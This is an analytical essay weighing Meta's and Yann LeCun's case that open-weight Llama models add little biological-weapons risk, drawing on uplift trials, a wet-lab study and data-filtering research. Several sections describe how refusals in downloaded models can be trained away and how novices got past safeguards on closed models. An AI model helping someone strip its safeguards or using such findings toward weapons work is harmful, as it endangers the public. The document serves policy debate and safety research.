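# Meta's and Yann LeCun's case that open-weight AI models add little biological risk

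## What Meta released and what Zuckerberg and LeCun argued

Since 2023, Meta has released a family of AI language models called Llama that people outside the company can download and run. Critics warned that a model anyone can download could help someone make a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, replied that releasing such models adds little to the danger. They argued that the information is already public, that laboratory work is the real obstacle, and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

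A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers by making the model predict missing or upcoming words in a huge amount of text. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines and retrain it to behave differently. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the file. Meta calls this "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, rejects Meta's usage because the Llama licences restrict who may use the models and for what.

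A closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and the public uses the model through an app or a paid interface. The developer can then filter requests, watch for abuse and cut users off. For example, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told senators in September 2023 that Chinese developers could not use ChatGPT because OpenAI controlled its interface (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Open Hearing*, 2024). Such controls are called safeguards, as are the refusals that developers train into a model. A developer can release an open-weight model with trained refusals but can't stop users from removing them.

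Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. The baseline is what the model is compared against. Suppose 20 people in 100 can complete a task with a search engine, and 25 can with a search engine and a new model. The uplift is five percentage points. But if 24 could already do it with an older model that anyone can download, the new one adds only one point. The same test result can look worrying or trivial depending on the baseline, and much of the argument between Meta and its critics is about which baseline is fair.

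### Llama from 2023 to 2025

Meta announced the first model, then spelled LLaMA, in February 2023, and did not intend it for the general public. LeCun told the senators that Meta had vetted the people who could download it, reserved it for researchers and academics, and not authorised commercial use. He called this a way to test what the system could be used for. The restriction lasted about a week, until somebody posted the weights online as a torrent in early March, where anyone could download them. When Senator Martin Heinrich asked how Meta decides what is safe to release, LeCun, without mentioning the leak, pointed to three years of earlier open language models, from which, he said, "the harm has not materialized so far."

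Meta's leaders debated every week whether its next model, Llama 2, should be open, according to LeCun's account at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, in 2026, which French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* recounts. He said that he and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, argued hard for release, and that Zuckerberg eventually decided in their favour. GZERO Media reported that Llama 2 came out in July 2023 in partnership with Microsoft. Its licence allowed free commercial use, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission.

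LeCun said at the hearing that Meta had prepared much more thoroughly this time. According to him, Meta removed the most toxic material from the training data, and a team separate from the model's builders spent thousands of hours trying to make it produce dangerous content. Hackers at the DefCon security conference also tried, and Meta offered rewards to outsiders who later found weaknesses.

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 that July. The largest version of 3.1 had 405 billion parameters, and Zuckerberg presented it as the first open model at the level of the best closed ones. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, again as downloadable weights under its own licence.

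Since Llama 2, each licence has come with an acceptable-use policy that forbids violence, weapons and other activities that risk death or bodily harm. Breaking the policy breaches the licence, which gives Meta a legal claim, but Meta has no way to detect violations when people run the model on their own computers. Meta also offers a filter, Llama Guard, first published in December 2023. It is a separate, smaller model that classifies users' messages and Llama's replies as safe or unsafe. Later versions have a category for weapons of mass destruction, including biological weapons. Developers who build products on Llama decide whether to install the filter.

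### The argument in four steps

Neither Zuckerberg nor LeCun set the case out as a list. Put in order, their statements from September 2023 to July 2024 come to this:

1. Models learn from public text, so the test is whether they add anything to what a search engine gives. Zuckerberg wrote this in his open letter of July 2024, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*: because the models learn from information already on the internet, the starting point should be whether a model makes more harm possible than the results of a quick search on Google. He was writing about harm in general. LeCun had applied the same test to biology in January 2024, in an interview that TIME published the next month. He cited a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, of whether current systems give malicious people any help in planning a biological weapon. By his summary, RAND had found that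 they do not. The models "can't invent new things", he said, and what they repeat from public data is there on Google anyway.

2. Instructions are not a weapon, because the laboratory work is the hard part. LeCun made this point in March 2024, in the conversation published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Having a list of instructions is one thing, he said, and building the weapon is "much harder than you might think". His comparison was a rocket engine: give precise instructions to 50 experienced engineers, and they will still blow up a dozen engines before one works. Biologists call the place where such work happens a wet lab, as opposed to work on paper or on a computer. The skill it takes is largely tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can hardly pass on in writing.

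3. Openness brings scrutiny, and it lets large defenders check small attackers. LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, his written statement to the same Senate committee, argued that open release lets more people test a model and find its weaknesses, which an open community can then repair in plain view. At the hearing he added that good people with AI are more numerous, better educated and better resourced than bad ones. Zuckerberg's letter has a version of both points, with governments and other large institutions as the defenders.

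4. So publishing the weights adds no meaningful risk. LeCun told TIME it was "just not true" that language models are so dangerous that governments need to regulate them. Zuckerberg went further in his letter and held that open models would be safer than the alternatives. Meta's own uplift study of Llama 3, which it published the same month, reported no significant uplift.

As another reason for calm, LeCun told Fridman that no country has used biological weapons, because an attacker has no way to protect its own population. But Japan used them in China during the Second World War. Even if the danger to their own population deters states, it would not obviously deter a small group that did not care about its own side.

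Both men limited the search-engine comparison to the models of the time. Zuckerberg conceded in the letter that individuals may one day be able to use AI to make "entirely new harms" out of information on the internet. If that happens, he can no longer rely on the information already being public, and his case depends on defenders staying stronger than attackers. LeCun made a similar concession to TIME, saying that "future systems are a different story." He described a choice between keeping the technology under wraps, in the hope that bad actors never get it, and pitting "my good AI against your bad AI" by opening it as widely as possible so that bad actors "always trail behind." He preferred the second option.

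LeCun wrote in his testimony that not every model can or should be open. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked what he was proposing, LeCun replied that the law should neither require openness nor regulate it out of existence. He wanted the basic technology to be open, while the products companies build on it could stay proprietary.

### LeCun's view and the company's

LeCun did not speak for Meta on all of this. He told the senators in writing that his job did not involve developing products or policies. The laboratory argument is his and does not appear in Zuckerberg's letter. He also believes that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, but Meta's case does not depend on that view.

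He gave TIME a calculation to support it. A large model of that period trained on about 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. At roughly two bytes each, that is 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries some 20 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in around 10<sup>15</sup> bytes by sight, 50 times as much as the model. LeCun concluded that most human knowledge comes from experience of the world and is never written down, and that a system trained only on text therefore lacks common sense and cannot really reason or plan.

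LeCun based what he said about weapons on this belief. If the knowledge that matters in a laboratory is not in text, a model trained on text cannot provide it, however large the model gets. Fridman made the connection, saying that turning written instructions into something physical takes a lot of knowledge that is not in the instructions, and LeCun replied, "Yeah, exactly." So LeCun had a reason to expect the laboratory barrier to remain through several generations of language models. Zuckerberg did not have that reason, since in the month of the TIME interview he had announced that one of Meta's central goals would be to make artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people across the board.

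They also differed on safeguards. Meta's releases relied on trained refusals, the use policy and Llama Guard. LeCun told Fridman that critics who call language models uncontrollable are right. The guardrails he had in mind for open systems belonged to a different design, which he calls objective-driven AI and which was a research programme in March 2024. In this design, a system works out its answer by satisfying goals and limits that its builders have fixed in advance.

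### Who gains from openness

Zuckerberg acknowledged that openness suited Meta. He wrote in the letter that Meta does not make its money by selling access to models, so giving Llama away does not undercut its revenue as it would for a closed developer. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, after years of building Meta's apps under Apple's rules. LeCun told Fridman that Meta also benefited because thousands of people had sent in ideas for improving Llama 2, and that Meta could buy useful products outsiders built on it. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) quoted doubters who said that Meta had come late to AI and was giving away a powerful model to open up the field.

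Zuckerberg, in turn, wrote that closed developers lobby governments against open models partly because open models threaten their income. LeCun had already made a similar charge in October 2023. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023), he accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" for rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. The interests on both sides are a reason to examine each side's evidence closely, but they do not determine whether a model helps anyone make a weapon.

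### Has LeCun changed his mind?

Nothing LeCun said publicly in 2026 suggests that he has changed his mind. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a startup working on the kind of AI he thinks should replace language models. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their own actions, and that this might make them dangerous. That concern is about unreliable machines, not machines that know too much. At VivaTech he acknowledged that language models are useful, even superhuman at translation and some coding, but described them as a means of spreading knowledge, like the printing press. He said that people who would block them because of their dangers were medieval obscurantists. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported in October that he was as dismissive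 as ever of the largest fears about AI.

But extinction is a different question from biological weapons, which French Tech Journal's account of the VivaTech talk does not mention. LeCun's fullest statement on biological weapons is still the one he made to Fridman in March 2024, about models that are now several generations old. It is unclear whether newer test results have changed his view on this point.

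Meta's position has shifted more visibly. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, Nolan (2025) read this as a possible sign of retreat. In June 2026 Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, and the heads of rival developers signed an open letter that warned of AI-derived bioweapons and asked for more safeguards, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Two months later, in an essay that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered, Zuckerberg again argued for open source, this time on the ground that control of superintelligent AI should not be limited to a few.

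## Whether models help more than a search engine, and whether the laboratory stops attackers

Before releasing Llama 3.1, Meta tested whether Llama 3 helped people plan an attack more than the internet alone did. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the study. Teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious biological or chemical attack, from obtaining the material to using it. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The control teams could use only the internet, while the rest also had Llama 3 connected to web search, calculation software and a library of several hundred scientific papers. Specialists scored the plans on criteria including scientific accuracy, detail and chance of success, using a Delphi process, in which experts compare their scores and reasons before settling on a final mark.

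The teams with Llama 3 did not score significantly higher. Meta got the same result when it analyzed the two model sizes separately, and when it separated biological from chemical plans. It concluded that the release had a low risk of adding to the danger. The baseline was fair, and Meta gave the model tools that many users in 2024 would not have set up.

But "not significant" means only that chance could easily explain the difference between the groups. How much uplift such a result rules out depends on the number of teams and how widely their scores vary. Meta published neither the number of teams nor the size of the difference. It mentioned a power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size, but did not say what effect size it used.

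If 10 in 100 people can finish a task with the internet alone and 20 in 100 can with a model, the model has doubled the number of capable people. But a trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Scoring plans on a scale, as Meta did, usually takes fewer people, but a small study can still miss a gain that matters. Meta's result makes it unlikely that Llama 3 turned beginners into competent planners in six hours. A moderate gain is still possible, and the result does not apply to longer projects or laboratory work. Meta also did not state whether the teams used a version with its refusals removed, which a determined user of an open-weight model would have.

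### The studies of January 2024

The RAND study that LeCun cited to TIME, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), had a similar design. Twelve teams of three researchers planned attacks over seven weeks, four with the internet alone and eight with the internet plus one of two language models. Eight experts then scored the plans from 1 to 9. Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average. If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur 64% of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

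The team scores in RAND's report are consistent with models having lowered the average plan's score by up to about 1.2 points or raised it by up to about 0.8 (the 95% confidence interval the scores imply). The average plan without a model scored 3.5, and "satisfactory" begins at 7. The study therefore rules out that the models of summer 2023 made the average plan satisfactory, though they may have improved it modestly.

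RAND also left the models' refusals in place. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web, and Mouton and colleagues thought this probably explained why the two groups scored alike. Someone running an open-weight model can avoid refusals, so the study supported open release less than LeCun suggested. Another result gives him some support, though. RAND added an extra team that was skilled at getting round refusals, and its plan scored highest of all, although fewer experts marked it. The researchers attributed the team's success to careful reading of published science, not to the model.

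OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a larger study published the same month, tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone had the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but OpenAI acknowledged that a study of 100 people could detect only very large effects. Only the biologists had a version of GPT-4 without refusals, which may partly explain why they gained more.

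Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected to OpenAI's statistical correction, without which the result would have counted as significant. He argued that neither study was conclusive. Still, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review published that December, noted that no study with an internet baseline had found a significant increase in risk. LeCun's claim was a reasonable description of models up to GPT-4.

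### What changed in 2025 and 2026

It did not hold for the next generation of models. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude whose safeguards Anthropic had removed. The groups had 8 to 10 people each, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). People with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer mistakes that would have ruined the plan. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

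Anthropic attributed the difference from RAND's result to better models. Better models probably explain most of it, but Anthropic had also removed the safeguards, which RAND had not. The groups were so small that the exact multiple deserves little weight, and a plan that scores 2.53 times as high does not make an attack 2.53 times as likely to succeed. Anthropic called such trials imperfect proxies because they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and the attacker's persistence.

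The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to laboratory practice. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, introduced it in the spring of 2025 to test knowledge that virologists pick up at the bench. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and offers between 4 and 10 statements, and the person or model must pick out all the correct ones. Virologists answered questions in their own specialities, with 15 to 30 minutes for each, and could use any resource except colleagues and language models. They averaged 22.1%, while the best model scored 43.8%, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the virologists. Epoch AI noted that by then models had close to perfect scores on most other public biology quizzes.

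A model's score on a test does not show whether a person would do better with the model's help. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes without. The other 47 had scientific and programming backgrounds, and most did one longer computing task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. Those with AI could use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

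The odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, were 4.16 times as high for people with models (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The headline result presents this as being 4.16 times as accurate, but accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, and the second score was higher than the virologists'. Novices with models also beat experts on two of the three other tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores.

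The participants knew whether they had AI, and a few found some of the test questions online, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the gap is large and appears on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The claim that language models add little to a search engine no longer holds for written biology problems. The models tested were closed and stronger than any Llama of the time, so the trial shows what open-weight models will probably do once they catch up.

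Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards on these models. This supports Meta's case, because keeping a model's weights closed does not by itself stop a novice from getting useful answers.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a planning trial in which 20 novices used one of two recent models and most scored zero. The trial had no internet-only group, so it cannot show whether either model helps novices more than a search engine does.

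### Why public information can still help

A model that learned from public text can still add something to it, just as a good teacher can help someone who has access to a library. Public information can be scattered over hundreds of papers, mixed with errors, and written for specialists. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, says there is a "stark qualitative difference" between getting a fully assembled answer and trying, probably without success, to find the pieces yourself.

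In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models helped novices on every set of tasks except a long virology exercise. Both groups received the published paper on which that exercise was based. The internet-only group scored 58.2% and the group with models 53.4%, which is not a meaningful difference. The researchers think that providing the paper removed the need to search for it, which suggests that much of the models' benefit comes from finding the right source. This evidence is weak, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to answer. It partly favours LeCun, since a model may add little for somebody who already knows which paper to read, but most beginners do not know that.

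Models also help by explaining concepts and correcting mistakes. When the researchers asked participants what had helped most, 35% chose explanations of concepts, 25% chose finding information, and only 12% chose detecting errors. But the models greatly increased how often people corrected major mistakes, and the researchers suspect that this accounts for more of the improvement than the explanations did. A search engine can find a page about a common mistake, but it doesn't point out the mistake in a user's draft.

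LeCun also claims that models cannot invent anything new. This assumes that they cannot go beyond their training text, and the new mathematical proofs that AI found in 2026 contradict that assumption.

Comparing models with search engines is also harder now that Google puts AI-written summaries above many of its search results. Zuckerberg could treat search and AI as separate when he wrote in 2024 of a quick search on Google. The researchers in the 2026 trials had to block or avoid the summaries to keep the internet-only groups free of language models.

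### The case for the laboratory barrier

LeCun can grant that a model finds, explains and corrects information better than a search engine and still argue, as in his rocket-engine comparison, that the attacker will fail in the laboratory. A biologist's tacit knowledge includes what healthy cells look like, how a step should feel when it goes well, and which parts of a written method people in the field ignore. An attacker also has to complete many steps in a row, and one unnoticed early mistake can ruin all the later ones.

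Mouton and colleagues found 36 biological attacks, with a median death toll of zero, among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The difficulty of laboratory work may explain this record, but so may a lack of people who want to try. Mouton and colleagues also attribute the failure of biological attempts by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo to a poor understanding of the bacterium it was using, a gap in knowledge that a good adviser might have filled.

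Even if laboratory work stops most attackers, better planning can increase the number who succeed. Suppose that 20 of 100 would-be attackers can produce a workable plan and one in ten of those can carry it out, so two succeed. If a model raises the number of planners to 40 and the same share can do the laboratory work, four succeed, which is still few but twice as many. LeCun's best reply is that the share would fall, because the people who need a model to write their plan are the most likely to fail in the laboratory. Researchers can test whether this is true.

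### The wet-lab trial

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest such test from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous content. Participants received only safety training and a short course on using language models, so they had to work out the methods themselves and choose materials from a list that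 included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). This is good evidence for LeCun's case as it applies to beginners. More than nine in ten failed even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy anything or hide what they were doing. The researchers had also simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, as one would expect if people learn bench skills by watching. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

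The result surprised most of the specialists and experienced forecasters who had made predictions, and several of them lowered their estimates of the risk, according to METR (2026). METR is a research group that evaluates AI models, and it took part in the trial.

Yet the trial does not show that the models made no difference. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a drop of about three-quarters to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

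People with models did better on four of the five tasks and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, which suggests a smaller benefit. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so they could not rule out that models slightly reduce the chance of success, but could largely rule out that models triple it.

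The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Experts had expected this task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the beginners managed it with the internet alone. In a 2024 pilot with only eight people, Anthropic found no uplift from Claude, but everyone did surprisingly well at some basic laboratory procedures. The need for tacit knowledge is evidently a high barrier for some techniques and a low one for others. If beginners can overcome parts of it with videos and patience, the difficulty of laboratory work protects us less than LeCun supposed, even where AI adds nothing.

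### Trained people and newer models

The trial covers only one kind of attacker, the beginner working alone. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about skilled people, such as a disgruntled virologist. Such a person already has the tacit knowledge, so the barrier LeCun describes largely doesn't apply to them, and a model can help with whatever they lack. Transformer reported that when Google and Anthropic had experts test their models, the models generally sped up experts' research but tended to confuse novices. METR called for work to begin on trials of expert teams, but warned that these would be much harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

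The trial's other limitation is its age. Participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025 and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. People may also have become better at using AI since then. In the trial, 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have examined it. But heavier use was not associated with more success at growing cells, so the benefit of using the models more skillfully is uncertain.

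A repeat of the trial with current models could find a much larger effect, but that would not mean a proportional increase in attacks. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high.

With a laboratory robot, a model might also do work that would otherwise require manual skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports a demonstration in which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran instructions for a robot, which then assembled DNA. But this was a single step, and according to Transformer, bioengineering still involves too many complicated steps to automate completely.

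## What changes when anyone can download the weights

The arguments about search engines and the difficulty of laboratory work apply to both closed and open-weight models. Publishing the weights adds danger only if people can do something with a downloaded model that the developer of a closed one could prevent.

Researchers have repeatedly shown that anyone with a model's weights can train away its refusals for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to build. Nobody monitors how people use a downloaded model either, so nobody notices a long series of worrying questions that might lead a closed model's developer to alert the police.

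Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. Developers can test a model only with the methods they have at the time, and users may later connect it to better tools or retrain it on new material. If a closed model proves more dangerous than expected, the developer can add a filter or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model can stop offering the download, but existing copies will keep working. In a July 2026 statement from Anthropic, Dario Amodei gave these reasons for thinking that open-weight models may carry a higher risk than closed ones.

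How much more biological risk open-weight models pose than closed ones depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work, and those safeguards hardly hindered the novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. But the developer of a closed model can strengthen its filters at any time, which Meta cannot do for a Llama model that somebody has already downloaded.

### The test of a modified Llama 2

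Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, examined what happens when a model's refusals are removed. They gave 17 people, from non-experts to biology graduate students, one to three hours to find out how to obtain a dangerous virus. The participants questioned both the standard Llama 2 and a version modified to answer anything. The researchers told them to state their pretended intentions openly so that the standard model would behave like a future model with reliable refusals.

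The standard model almost always refused, while the modified one nearly always tried to help. No participant obtained a complete plan, though one came very close. All but one found the modified model much more helpful, though it invented facts and references that wasted a lot of their time. In the researchers' own tests, it could lead a user through the easiest route quickly if the user could recognise its wrong answers, which beginners often can't.

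Critics objected that the study could not show uplift because no group worked with a search engine alone. Gopal and colleagues acknowledged that the information was already public. They were concerned about future models, and wrote that the models of 2023 had arguably not yet reached the point where open release does more harm than good.

The reply is fair, but it means the study shows only that if a model gives real uplift, its refusals will not limit that uplift once the weights are public. In 2023 nobody had shown that models gave real uplift. The later trials with novices show that they do on written biology problems, although those trials used closed models.

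The researchers proposed liability and mandatory insurance rather than a ban on open release. Developers would be liable for catastrophes that people cause with released or stolen weights. Premiums would rise with a model's biological capability, so a model with none would be cheap to insure.

### Outside scrutiny

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg argued that openness makes AI safer because outsiders can inspect a model and find its flaws. This works well for ordinary software, where maintainers publish a fix and users install it to protect themselves. But a person who wants a model's help with a weapon will keep using the unfixed copy. TIME reported that Zuckerberg applied the argument to unintentional harm, where it is more persuasive because users want the fix too.

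Scrutiny can still make later models safer. Researchers outside the large companies need weights to study how safeguards fail and to build better ones, and some of that work concerns biology. *Deep Ignorance*, a study of how to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of models, used Meta's Llama 3.3 to list the terms for its filter. But the models it trained were small, so this kind of research does not always need the weights of the most capable models.

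Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft backed a July 2026 industry letter opposing broad restrictions on open-weight models, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Outlines its Position on Open-Weight AI* (2026). Amodei did not sign it. He agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but rejected the claims that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and wanted developers to settle the question by testing capable models, both open and closed, before release.

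### Whether larger defenders can stop smaller attackers

Zuckerberg's main answer to deliberate misuse was that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can hold a lone attacker in check because they have more computing power. He gave the example of Meta's social networks, where the company's AI systems catch threats from less sophisticated actors who use smaller systems.

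Meta can do this because every post passes through its servers, where it can delete a harmful one within seconds. If it misses one, the damage is usually limited. Nobody has that control over a virus. Gopal and colleagues pointed out that COVID-19 variants spread around the world in weeks, while countermeasures took more than a year to develop and distribute. Amodei expects defence against a new pandemic virus to take several years even in the best case. LeCun's point that instructions are not enough to make a weapon also applies to vaccines. More computing power may speed up the design, but people still have to test, manufacture and deliver the vaccine.

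Meta could reply that defenders can act before an outbreak. An attacker also has to do slow physical work, which gives suppliers time to refuse an order or the police time to notice something. AI could help with both, but governments can use closed models for this, so it is not a reason to give attackers the weights. Open release mainly helps defenders whom closed developers serve badly, such as a laboratory that cannot send sensitive data to an outside company or a virologist whose legitimate questions a closed model refuses. These benefits are real, but nobody seems to have measured them against the risk.

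Defenders may also have better models than attackers. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander estimates that the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years. That may be enough time to repair software, but it is a short time to develop and produce a vaccine. Defenders have this lead because the best models are closed, so the lead doesn't support Zuckerberg's case for giving everyone similar models.

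A forum post, *Some thoughts on open-source AI (copied over from a recent twitter thread)*, proposes giving defenders a guaranteed head start if open models catch up. Developers would have to let defenders use a new model for a set period before publishing its weights, much as security researchers warn a software company before they publish a flaw. For biology, the period would have to be long enough to improve physical defences, and a developer competing on monthly releases would find such a delay hard to accept.

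### Whether states would steal the models anyway

Zuckerberg also wrote that closing American models would not keep them from China. He argued that a model fits on a thumb drive and that most technology companies are far from being able to stop a determined spy. He may well be right. But states already employ virologists, and a state that steals a model has little reason to publish it. Individuals and small groups would gain most from a downloadable model, and theft by a government does not give them access to it.

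The argument is stronger if the stolen copy leaks to the public, as the first LLaMA did. It is stronger still if another developer has already published an equally capable model, because Meta's release would then add little risk even if no closed model were stolen. Whether such a model exists depends on when Meta releases its own, and the answer can change with every new model.

### Zuckerberg's essay of August 2026

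Zuckerberg returned to the subject on 10 August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He still argued that defenders will have more computing power, and added that in some cases they will also have more advanced models. But he no longer compared models with a Google search. He described the concern that capabilities which help scientists design drugs could also help bad actors design harmful compounds, and said it calls for "additional humility" because there are few precedents for judging how likely this is.

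His main reason for calm was that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and this has rarely become a significant problem, perhaps, he wrote, because it is not profitable in the way cyberattacks are. But the number of past attacks depended on how many people had both the wish and the skill to carry them out. If models give the skill to more people, the past rate is a poor guide to the future one. A lack of profit also does not deter a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which was not after money.

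Zuckerberg wanted AI companies to keep reducing biological and chemical risks in their models. He asked governments to control the production and distribution of harmful materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and to approve new treatments faster. Both government measures would help whether or not Meta published weights. He also wrote that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples emerge. A company could apply a new policy to a closed model already in use, but Meta could apply one only to models whose weights it had not yet published.

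The journalist Casey Newton, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objected in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle a harm that nobody can correct by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic. Zuckerberg had come closer to an answer in an opinion article published two weeks earlier. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he proposed broad access as the solution for cybersecurity, but for biological risks he wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate on responsible deployment. He did not explain how they would do that once anyone could download the model.

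Most of Zuckerberg's essay is about a different danger, centralized control of AI. He called it the "most dangerous scenario" for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He wrote that someone with the only superintelligent lawyer would win unfairly in court, but that justice would improve if everyone had one. He also told Axios in an interview (*Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control*) that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any particular danger that other people raise.

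The comparison works for lawyers because each side's lawyer can answer the other's, but people who have their own AI model can still be infected by a virus.

The argument about centralization could still be right. Some added biological risk might be worth accepting if control of AI by a few companies or governments would be a worse disaster than a pandemic, or a much more likely one. But that is a different claim from saying that open weights add little risk, and Zuckerberg would need to estimate both dangers to support it.

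He would also need to show that spreading power requires downloadable weights. Much of his plan is for Meta to offer free personal assistants to billions of people, which it could do with a closed model. Downloadable weights spread power further because no company can later withdraw them or change their terms, but this also means no company can stop their misuse.

Other critics doubted that Meta's plan would keep AI under control or spread power. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who asked why Meta thinks anyone could control something far smarter than people. He wants governments to pause advanced AI development. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important, but said that only Meta would benefit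 if everyone used systems Meta designed.

Closed developers still face the charge LeCun made in 2023. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. Amodei denied wanting a ban, and the testing he proposed would cover Anthropic's own models.

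### Keeping dangerous text out of the training data

Refusals fail after release because the model still has the knowledge it was trained to withhold. A developer could instead remove dangerous material from the training text, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text. Their strictest filter removed any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which came to between 8% and 9% of the main training set. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small model that judged whether they were actually dangerous.

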